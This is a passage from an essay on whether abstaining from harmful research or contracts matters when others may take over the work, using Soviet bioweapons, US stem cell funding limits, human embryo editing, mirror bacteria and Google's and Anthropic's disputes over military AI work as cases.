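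Inspectors could probably have caught large-scale production more easily than research, which can look the same whether its purpose is offensive or defensive. When British and American experts visited Soviet sites in 1991, their hosts lied to them about what they were seeing. Russia agreed in 1992 to open its military laboratories, but it demanded access to American ones in return and argued over definitions until the talks collapsed in 1996. Russia's military laboratories remain closed. Rivals who want to verify a pause in AI development would also have to decide how much access to give one another.

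### If the Soviet Union had believed it

Abstention reassures a rival only if the rival believes it. If Soviet leaders had been certain that the Americans had stopped, Ovchinnikov would have found it harder to argue that the Soviet Union was falling behind, and the officers who wanted to close the programme might have won. On this view, the deception operation worked against the main benefit that the renunciation could have had for Soviet behaviour.

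Even if Soviet leaders had believed that the Americans had given up biological weapons, that would not have been enough to stop their own programme. The belief would have let a government that only wanted to match the Americans relax, but it would have given one that wanted an advantage more reason to go ahead. Brezhnev reportedly told colleagues in 1971 that they would cooperate with the West for a while but continue massive military programmes, and would be able to gain the upper hand by the mid-1980s. The generals would also still have worried about China, and Ovchinnikov would still have wanted his laboratories.

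The purpose of the weapons is also unclear. Leitenberg found no evidence of a working system that could have delivered them to the mainland United States, so he thinks the targets must have been in Europe or China. Zilinskas thinks planners may also have hoped to use them against Americans who had survived a nuclear war. Leitenberg suggests that the military and the arms industry may have kept expanding the programme without a clear plan for using the weapons. If so, events in Washington mattered less than either side of the replaceability argument assumes.

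### Effects on other countries

The renunciation prevented any harm that the American programme might later have done. It also made the Convention possible, since the United States had opposed the British idea of a separate ban on biological weapons as recently as 1968. For more than twenty years, the Convention was the only treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction.

Iraq built a biological weapons programme despite the treaty and the American example. United Nations inspectors were still investigating it in the mid-1990s, while Russia was negotiating to sell Iraq a new production plant. Other countries may have decided against such weapons because of the treaty or the American example, but governments rarely record why they never started a programme. Discouraging poorer countries, as Nixon hoped to do, may have been the most important effect of his decision, but it is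 also the hardest to measure.

The norm didn't stop the Soviet programme, but it made Soviet leaders hide the weapons, so they could not openly use them to deter an enemy. In 1990, when an official brought the government's written denial to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov said he knew none of it was true.

The treaty also gave other governments grounds to complain. As many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, British and American leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Soviet documents prove that he knew about it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and he ordered the programme to end. But he left the same military officials in charge, and Russia later went back to denying that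 there had ever been an offensive programme.

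## American limits on stem cell funding, 2001 to 2009

Economists could measure what happened after President George W. Bush limited federal funding for some stem cell research in August 2001, because stem cell researchers publish their results. Nobody can say how much Soviet work on biological weapons replaced American work, because the Soviet programme was secret.

Human embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old. They can keep dividing and turn into any of the body's 200 or so types of cell, so doctors hope to use them to replace cells lost to diabetes, Parkinson's disease or spinal injuries. Researchers usually take them from embryos left over from fertility treatment, and removing the cells destroys the embryo. The cells then multiply in the laboratory as a "line", which researchers can divide and share. James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human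 embryonic stem cells in 1998.

### What the policy allowed

Thomson relied on private money, much of it from the biotechnology company Geron. The Dickey Amendment barred the use of federal health funds for research that destroyed embryos. In 1999 government lawyers concluded that the law did not cover later work on cells taken from those embryos. The Clinton administration planned to fund such work, including work on new cell lines, if someone else had paid to derive them. It left office before making any grants.

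Under Bush's policy, the federal government abstained from only part of embryonic stem cell research. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), federal money could pay for research on existing lines, provided that the embryos were left over from fertility treatment and that the donors had given informed consent and received no payment. It could not pay for research on lines from newly destroyed embryos, or for creating or cloning embryos. Companies, charities and states could still fund all of this work.

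Bush expected more than 60 stem cell lines to be available, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) eventually listed 78. But an unpublished NIH analysis found only 15 that American scientists could get, according to California Healthline's *Fewer Stem Cell Lines Available for Federally Funded Research Than Expected*. Of the others, 31 belonged to foreign laboratories that had no interest in sending them to the United States, and 17 had failed to grow or been withdrawn. By 2008 the number available had reached 21 (Johnson and Williams, 2008, *Stem Cell Research*).

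Scientists with federal grants could use newer stem cell lines only in a separate, privately funded laboratory. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was "limiting" his effort in the field because setting up such a laboratory took time and money from other work.

### Why Bush limited the money and not the research

Bush (2001), in *The President's Radio Address*, said he did not want taxpayers' money to "sanction or encourage further destruction of human embryos". The government could avoid sanctioning the destruction, and so being complicit in it, by not paying for it, whatever anyone else did. Whether federal money would encourage the destruction depended on how scientists and other funders responded, including whether other funders would replace any money the government withheld.

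The policy followed the Dickey Amendment. *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (President's Council on Bioethics, 2004) explains that the amendment limited federal funding but did not restrict what scientists could lawfully do. Bush tried to help medical research as far as he could without rewarding anyone for destroying more embryos. Congress later passed bills to loosen the limits, which he vetoed in 2006 and 2007.

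By 2009 there were more than 700 privately funded lines, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Human embryonic stem cell lines may now be submitted*. The policy may still have saved some embryos, since scientists might have derived even more lines if federal grants could have paid for research on them.

### Measuring the American shortfall

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, started with 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from an NIH report of June 2001. They counted the papers published each year from 1996 to 2007 that cited at least one of these, reasoning that later work in the field would almost always do so. They classified each citing paper as American or foreign by the address of its main contact author.

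The comparison group was 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes. Stem cell research and RNA interference both took off in 1998, each after a breakthrough in the United States, and scientists considered them similarly important. The techniques were so different that researchers could not easily switch between them, and no government policy singled out RNA interference.

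Furman and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare American with foreign output in each field, before and after the policy. The numbers of papers per year in this table are invented to show how the calculation works:

| Field | US, before | US, after | Elsewhere, before | Elsewhere, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells | 100 | 120 | 100 | 250 |
| RNA interference | 200 | 400 | 200 | 500 |

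In RNA interference, American output started equal to foreign output and ended at 80% of it. If the same had happened in stem cell research, Americans would have published 200 papers, or 80% of the foreign total of 250. They published 120, or 40% fewer, even though their output rose by a fifth.

The real calculation also adjusted for the age of each early paper and how often scientists cited it. Furman and colleagues concluded that American output was 35% to 40% below the expected level after the policy, with most of the shortfall in the first three years. They repeated the analysis with two other comparison groups. Here are the estimated shortfalls:

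| Comparison group | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | 51% | 59% | 29% |
| Neighbouring papers in the same journals | 37% | 46% | 23% |
| Adult and animal stem cells | 28% | 36% | None |

The shortfall in 2002 and 2003 appears in every comparison, so it is probably real. The later shortfall is less certain. Adult and animal stem cells are the least reliable comparison, because many laboratories worked on these as well as embryonic cells. This comparison overstates the shortfall if researchers switched from embryonic cells to adult or animal ones, and understates it if the policy put people off stem cells altogether.

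The 2001 shortfall can't be due mainly to the policy, because Bush announced it in August and a project usually takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists had already held back because the 2000 election left them unsure about future funding. There was also an apparent shortfall of 36% in 1999, but the field was so small that this could easily be chance.

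### Did American research really fall behind?

Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, rejected the idea of an American decline. They counted only papers whose authors had experimented on the cells, and found that American teams wrote 41% of them from 2002 to 2006 and 42% from 2007 to 2011. They also thought RNA interference was a poor comparison, because ordinary molecular biology laboratories could take it up, whereas embryonic stem cells were scarce and hard to grow.

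That is a reasonable criticism, but a steady share after 2001 doesn't rule out a loss at the start. Löser and colleagues also had very few papers to count in those years. They found only 31 worldwide in 2003, 14 of them American. Furman and colleagues had more data because they included every paper that cited the early work, but many of those papers may have had little to do with growing human embryonic cells.

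In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues found that Americans contributed to 34% of papers in both fields over about a decade, and concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect after a brief lag. The studies disagree about the size of the early loss, but none found that the United States had permanently lost its lead.

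The clearest loss was in deriving new stem cell lines. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (Moon and Cho, 2014) estimated that the American share of this work fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, then recovered to 27% in 2006–2008. The 25% figure rests on only two American papers and the 14% figure on five. The American share of research on turning stem cells into other types of cell rose from 25% to 32%. The federal government had never funded the derivation of lines, but after 2001 a new line was less useful to American scientists because they couldn't use federal grants to study it.

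### Who filled the gap

Much of the replacement money went to American scientists who were already in the field or wanted to enter it. Furman and colleagues thought private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the policy, though they had no exact figures. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The average shortfall was 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions. The top universities had almost fully recovered by 2004, while the others were still behind in 2007.

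American scientists also worked with colleagues in countries that had fewer restrictions. The number of papers they wrote together fell below the expected level in 2001 but not afterwards. In Moon and Cho's data, 70% of American papers on deriving new stem cell lines had a foreign co-author, compared with 37% of American papers on turning stem cells into other cells.

State governments were slower. In 2004, California's voters approved a bond measure to pay for stem cell research. Science 2.0's *The academic biomedical workforce is aging and it will affect academic funding* criticises the measure as a rush to spend $3 billion of taxpayers' money. But no state funded any projects until New Jersey did in December 2005, and American output had started to recover in 2004. State money therefore can't explain the start of the recovery, though it probably helped later.

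By 2007 the states were providing $250 million a year, according to Vakili and colleagues, while the NIH spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2008. From about 2007, publications rose quickly in the states that had started funding early and fell in states that never funded the research. Some of this difference would probably have appeared anyway, because states such as California and Massachusetts were already strong in biology.

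It is harder to tell how much foreign governments were responding to Bush. Britain's House of Commons approved embryonic stem cell research in December 2000, before he took office. Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher in San Francisco, had decided to move to Britain by July 2001. Laboratories in South Korea and Singapore had also derived lines before the policy. All three countries did relatively well in the field, as these shares of the world's papers from Vakili and colleagues show:

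| Country | Embryonic stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8% | 6% |
| South Korea | 5% | 2% |
| Singapore | 4% | 1% |

These countries might have specialised in stem cells whatever the United States did. Better evidence of replacement comes from interviews in China, India and Brazil by Dominique McMahon, a researcher at the University of Toronto. Several people in each country said they saw the field as an opportunity because countries such as the United States were reluctant to pursue it.

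### How much of the lost work did foreign scientists replace?

The 35% to 40% shortfall overstates the share of American research that the world lost if any work moved abroad, because difference-in-differences counts that work twice. In the invented example, suppose that 25 of the 250 foreign papers replaced American ones. Without the American limits, foreign scientists would have published 225 papers, so the expected American figure falls from 200 to 180. The true American loss is then 60 papers, or 33%, and foreign scientists replaced 25 of those 60, or 42%.

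Furman and colleagues found that stem cell research output from 2002 to 2007 was 8% above the level predicted from research on RNA interference, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They describe this as worldwide output, but their model accounts for the American shortfall separately, so the figure applies to research outside the United States.

American and foreign output were about equal before the policy, so suppose each would have reached 50 papers without it. An 8% increase would bring foreign output to 54 papers. American output averaged 41% less than foreign output, relative to the comparison field, which would make it about 32 papers. By this rough estimate, foreign scientists added 4 papers while Americans lost 18, a replacement rate of about 22%.

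But the estimate for foreign output is too imprecise to show whether the world ended up with less research. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% below the expected level to about twice that level, and a 26% increase would have been enough to replace all the lost American output. The study does give good evidence that research shifted away from the United States for a few years.

A citation count can't show whether the research became less careful, because it doesn't measure how laboratories treated their donors. Federal grants come with ethical rules, so a government that withholds money gives up some control over how scientists work. Johnson and Williams reported concerns that the state programmes might lack proper ethical oversight.

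### Hwang Woo-suk

Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University looks like an example of a careless actor taking over when others abstain. In February 2004 his team announced that it had taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo. In May 2005 it said it could do this much more efficiently, using cells from patients. Stem cells made this way would be genetically identical to the patient's own, so the immune system would be less likely to reject them.

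Cloning requires human eggs, which doctors collect after giving a woman hormone injections. In November 2005 an American co-author accused Hwang of ethical misconduct. Hwang then admitted that two junior members of his laboratory had donated eggs and that other donors had been paid. Junior researchers may find it hard to refuse when their boss needs eggs. Bush's rules for federal funding excluded stem cell lines from paid donors.

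The results were false too. In December a Korean co-author said the team had fabricated the research in the 2005 paper, and Hwang agreed to retract it. In January 2006 the university announced that the results in the 2004 paper had also been deliberately fabricated.

Hwang was careless, but there is little reason to think Bush's policy gave him his opportunity. Clinton's guidelines had also ruled out federal funding for cloning human embryos, so Hwang would not have faced more federally funded American competition if Bush had adopted them. Americans could still attempt cloning with private money, so they had not left the field to him. More American competition might have exposed the fraud sooner, but it might also have increased the pressure to announce results.

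Hwang influenced the American debate more than American policy seems to have influenced his work. Moon and Cho say that the announcement of patient-matched cells alarmed American scientists who thought their country's policies were too restrictive. These scientists, like the Allied physicists who feared a German bomb, worried about a rival's progress that turned out not to exist.

### Stem cells without embryos

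In November 2007, teams in Kyoto and Wisconsin turned human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. This offered a way to make patient-matched cells without eggs or embryos. The break-even formula assumes that a replacement does the same work, but these scientists pursued the same medical goal by a different method that avoided the harm that had led Bush to abstain.

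It is unclear whether the American limits contributed to this. The Kyoto team had developed the method in mice, and Japan had its own restrictions on embryo research. Scientists also still wanted embryonic cells, partly to check whether the new cells behaved the same way.

President Barack Obama ended Bush's policy on 9 March 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service (2009), the NIH could then fund research on newer lines, but the Dickey Amendment still prevented it from paying anyone to derive them.

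## Scientists hold back from editing human embryos

American stem cell researchers could carry on if they found private money. In 2015, leading scientists asked for stricter restraint in a neighbouring field, saying that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, whoever was paying. In 2018, a scientist in China announced that he had started such a pregnancy.

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, or of the egg or sperm that forms it, so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. Doctors already edit blood cells to treat sickle cell disease, but patients don't pass those changes on.

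The usual tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen point. Scientists then try to get the cell to repair the cut with the sequence they want. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and the repair can go wrong. CRISPR may also edit only some of an embryo's cells, which is called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't be sure the others are sound.

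### What the 2015 statement asked for

In April 2015 Junjiu Huang of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first report of using CRISPR on human embryos, which were not viable. According to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018), top Western journals had rejected the paper because it didn't follow ethics rules and contained little science. An obscure journal in Beijing then published it. Journals can keep a result out of print only if they all refuse it, as American editors did with fission papers in 1940.

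That December, the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organisers' statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), said that laboratory research "is clearly needed and should proceed", including research on embryos. Scientists should not use edited embryos to establish a pregnancy. Clinical use would be "irresponsible" until two conditions were met:

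- Researchers had resolved the safety questions and weighed the risks against the benefits and alternatives.
- There was broad agreement in society that the particular use was appropriate.

The statement had no legal force, and it asked scientists to revisit the question regularly. The United States, however, imposed a binding restriction through a provision in the 2016 federal spending law. According to an interview published by Scholastica, the provision stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve clinical trials, from reviewing any that involve edited embryos. Congress has renewed it every year since.

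### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui was a biophysicist and entrepreneur at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He wanted to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) quotes the official Chinese investigation, which found that he had organised a secret team from June 2016 and later recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not.

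In a YouTube video on 25 November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls. He then told a second international summit, in Hong Kong, that another woman was pregnant with an edited embryo.

The experiment offered the children almost no medical benefit, because clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm before fertilisation. He Jiankui's team also washed the sperm, but didn't tell the couples that this was enough to prevent infection. The consent form called the project "AIDS Vaccine Research" and didn't explain what might happen if the editing changed the wrong DNA. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* puts the value of the fertility treatment, care and allowances offered to the parents at $40,000, which may have made it harder for them to weigh the risks.

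According to Chen and colleagues, neither twin had the exact CCR5 deletion that the team wanted, and both had unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA. The investigators found that the team had forged the ethics approval. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so healthy people had taken the blood tests in their place.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China had no explicit, binding rules on editing human genes at the time, although guidelines from 2003 ruled out implanting a modified embryo.

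### The people who knew

Many scientists outside He Jiankui's team knew about his embryo-editing experiment in advance, but it went ahead anyway. *The Untold Story of the 'Circle of Trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that a public relations specialist He had hired listed five dozen outsiders who knew or suspected before the news broke. A norm with no legal force depends on people being willing to object and on someone with the power to intervene hearing them.

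He Jiankui may also have expected praise. Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?*, note that he had spoken at meetings on the ethics of embryo editing and cited a 2017 report by the American academies in his defence. Chen and colleagues give more weight to China's drive to overtake Western science. The government had chosen He Jiankui for its main scientific talent programme, and the website of the *People's Daily*, an official newspaper, at first celebrated the births as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the article after the outcry. More than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars denounced the experiment within a day or so, as *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes.

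### Did restraint leave the first attempt to a careless scientist?

On one reading, the careful scientists abstained and left the first attempt to He Jiankui, who was far less careful. Their restraint may even have helped to motivate him, since he liked to talk of "world firsts" and could only be first because nobody else had tried. If a well-regulated clinic had gone ahead in 2017, he would have had less to gain.

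A careful clinic would not have gone ahead in 2017. Scientists held back because they thought nobody could yet edit an embryo safely, and skill in the laboratory would not have solved the problem of mosaicism. The replaceability argument compares a careful and a careless person doing the same work, so it fits this case poorly, because being careful mostly meant not doing the work.

On the other reading, restraint largely held. He Jiankui went to prison, and no one is known to have followed his example in the next few years. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who edited embryos in the laboratory at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark that in six years in the field he had seen no sign of anyone pushing the technique towards clinical use until 2025.

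The break-even formula shows what the first reading would need. Suppose that He Jiankui's experiment produced three children, counting the second pregnancy, and that all three replaced births that careful clinics would otherwise have brought about. The replacement rate then depends on how many births the clinics gave up:

| Births the clinics gave up | Replacement rate | How many times as harmful his work must be for restraint to increase harm |
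|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | More than 1.7 |
| 20 | 15% | More than 6.7 |
| 100 | 3% | More than 33 |

The figure in the last row is probably too high. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can test their embryos and choose a healthy one, so they need editing only if every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 such diseases, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples in that position. Over ten years that is about 100 births at most, and few clinics would have been ready to start in 2015. If the true number was nearer five, the harm from He Jiankui's recklessness could easily have outweighed the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

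However, if He Jiankui would have edited embryos whatever other scientists did, their restraint didn't cause his experiment and the replacement rate was zero. His secrecy and forged papers suggest that he was determined, but his interest in being first suggests that a rival might have changed his plans. Few people followed him, but this is weak evidence that punishment deterred others, since few parents needed the technique and it didn't work well.

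### Companies enter the field

Three American start-ups planning to edit embryos attracted attention in 2025. One was Manhattan Genomics, originally called Manhattan Project, founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted it to be "the company that does this in the light", with transparency and good intentions. Tie, whose former husband is He Jiankui, has also said there is no way to stop embryo editing (Kleeman, 2026, *‘There is no way to stop this’*).

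These statements make up most of the replaceability argument, but taking part could also make the race worse. Manhattan Genomics said on its website that it was campaigning to revise the spending provision that keeps edited embryos out of American clinical trials. A revision could also open the field to less careful companies, depending on its terms.

Manhattan Genomics has since closed, and so has Bootstrap Bio, a California company that hoped to make genetic enhancement as ordinary as glasses. Both blamed internal conflict and lack of money, according to a WIRED report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished in April 2026. In March 2026, Tie replaced her company with Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States, under independent ethical review, on severe inherited diseases. By September it was testing its methods on cells in New York, according to *This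 startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026).

Several states have "Right to Try" laws, which are meant to let seriously ill patients use unapproved treatments, and Tie has pointed to them as a way around the federal restrictions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026). The center campaigns against heritable editing.

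The third company, Preventive, has wealthier backers. They include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley’s race to produce genetically engineered humans*. Preventive is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business with a stated social purpose. It says it aims to find out whether newer editing methods are safe enough to correct devastating genetic conditions. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that it was also considering experiments outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

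In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and two allied organisations responded by calling for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. ISCT (2025) cited too little evidence of safety, few patients who would benefit as other therapies improve, and no global agreement on the ethics. The organisations repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after reports about the companies. Some of their members develop gene therapies for people already born. These developers have good reason to fear a scandal, but they may also lose business if embryo editing succeeds.

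How long people would wait before using embryo editing in patients is a rough measure of how careful they are, though it partly reflects honest disagreement about the science. The three organisations said it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, thought in June 2025 that the technique was three to five years from being ready for patients. At a conference in Berkeley that month, Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, raised the idea of implanting edited embryos abroad and said that with enough money "you could probably get this done" in 12 to 24 months.

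Laboratory research, which the 2015 statement encouraged, is making it easier to take the forbidden step of starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, on human embryos. *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely* (Palmgren, 2026) reports that the method avoided the large chromosome damage common with ordinary CRISPR, but not mosaicism or unintended edits. "The cat's out of the bag," Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American. Scientists who abstain from starting pregnancies can still shorten the time a less careful company would need to start one.

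### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, setting a limit at a much earlier stage of research than scientists had for embryo editing. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems recognise and break down microbes using molecules that fit the normal forms, so they might fail to stop it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it.

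The scientists asked researchers not to try to make a mirror organism, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some signatories were giving up their own plans, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped after studying the risks. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, another signatory, later said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea.

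There is less agreement about research that leads towards mirror life. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that mirror-image molecules can't reproduce by themselves and might make good medicines. Scientists therefore still have to decide which research to restrict. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes scientists pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. If restrictions apply only to the last stages of research, researchers may develop most of what a mirror cell needs, but if they apply too early, chemists with no interest in making organisms will lose useful work and have a reason to ignore the rules.

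Nobody has broken the norm against making mirror life so far, but nobody has yet been able to make it. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in ten to 30 years. The absence of a rival is therefore weak evidence about the replacement rate. By publishing their warning, the scientists also alerted potential attackers to a weapon they might not have thought of. An American scientist's writings on germ warfare had reportedly encouraged the Soviet programme in a similar way. The scientists were betting that their warning would produce enough early restraint to outweigh the risk from publicity.

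### What keeps others from taking over

Before he co-founded Preventive, Lucas Harrington estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapies for people already born often cost millions. Fertility clinics already have the embryos and much of the equipment. A norm against editing embryos therefore has to hold in many places, and it fails if someone breaks it in just one, as He Jiankui did. A mirror cell would take years of work by specialists who would need large grants, so a few funders could do much more to prevent one than to prevent embryo editing.

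National law stops companies at home but may lead them to work abroad. Bootstrap Bio considered running gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical research. Patents can restrict companies in more countries than a single medical regulator can. The Broad Institute, which licenses several of the main editing tools, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable editing. But non-profit institutions and government agencies don't need a written licence for internal research, and a company willing to break medical rules may also ignore a patent.

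Potential profits also matter. Few couples need editing to avoid a disease, which limits the legitimate market, but many more might pay for a taller or cleverer child. Berry told the Berkeley conference that heritable editing was "only for enhancement". Intelligence depends on so many genes that experts doubt editing could raise it much, but investors may put money into the idea before anyone knows whether it works. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, thinks that if some parents enhanced their children, others would feel pressure to follow.

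Mirror bacteria offer no comparable benefit, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without building a living cell. Companies therefore have little reason to break the norm. A government or group that wanted a weapon might still try, and a journal's refusal or the loss of a grant would do little to stop it.

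## Google and Anthropic turn down military AI work

If one company refuses to supply a technology, a government can pay another to do so. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has twice had to turn to another company for AI. In 2018 Google decided to stop analysing drone footage for the department. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let it use the AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human decision.

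Google gave up a whole project, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep nearly all of its military work but lost it because the Pentagon would not accept those two limits.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. AI software picked out objects such as vehicles so analysts could look more closely. Google supplied some of this software and said it was for non-offensive uses. Many of its employees learned about the contract only in early 2018 and feared the same analysis would help the military choose targets.

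About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. The petitioners anticipated the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, and replied that this made it no less risky for Google, whose products reached billions of people. Their reply concerned Google's own conduct and reputation, so it didn't depend on whether anyone else would take over the work.

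In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which lapsed in March 2019. Managers had told employees that the contract was worth $9 million, but leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff expected the work to eventually bring in $250 million a year. Google also published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

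Other companies took over the work. Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, reportedly became a main contractor by the end of 2019 and built what is now called the Maven Smart System. Microsoft and Amazon received contracts later reported to be worth about $30 million and $20 million, respectively.

Any replacement rate calculated from these sums depends on what Google would have earned. The two contracts were worth more than five times the $9 million that Google's managers mentioned, but only a fifth of what its sales staff hoped to earn in one year. Maven was also growing, so some of the new money would have gone to other companies even if Google had stayed. The better evidence of replacement is that the Pentagon kept Maven going and made it central to its operations. Google's departure may have slowed the project, but the Pentagon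 had nine months' notice to find other suppliers, and outsiders have no measure of any delay.

### Google returns

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. In late April 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted such terms.

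Nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000. This time the managers did not give way, and told employees that Google "proudly" worked with the US military. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had left technology workers with less influence. She also said Google had learned from the earlier revolt and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

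By 2026 Google could also point out that several other companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Its employees had already rejected that kind of argument in 2018. Each company that signed made it easier for the next one to say that refusing would change nothing.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had meanwhile taken on some work of the kind Google had given up. Palantir's Maven software used prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to a Reuters report cited by The Jerusalem Post, which also described Anthropic as the AI company that had courted national-security officials most aggressively. The company that takes over such work therefore does not always have a reputation for carelessness.

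The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the agencies use Claude for purposes it restricted elsewhere, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

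Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also objected to surveillance, partly because legislators had written the law before AI could process so much information. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which would amount in practice to mass surveillance. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not have ruled out the surveillance that worried Anthropic.

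The dispute then went as follows:

- **Autumn 2025:** The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits.
- **9 January 2026:** Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.
- **24 February:** Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns.
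- **26 February:** Amodei publicly refused, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.
- **27 February:** President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he was labelling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.
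- **3 March:** Hegseth formally made the designation, and Anthropic received notice the next day.
- **5 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about 1 September.

Within hours of Trump's and Hegseth's statements, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American. OpenAI had previously said it supported Anthropic's two limits.

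Anthropic has used the replaceability argument to justify building powerful AI, and its policy on pausing training raises the same question. Yet it turned down the Pentagon's terms even though it knew rivals might accept them. It told the court that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". This reason is close to Williams's point about George, if a company can have integrity in his sense.

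### Two labels and two courts

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and challenges to the two labels go to different courts. The first law, Section 3252, covers the Pentagon's national-security systems and defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert such a system. Anthropic challenged the label under this law, along with the announcements of 27 February, in the federal district court in San Francisco. It challenged the label under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

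| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
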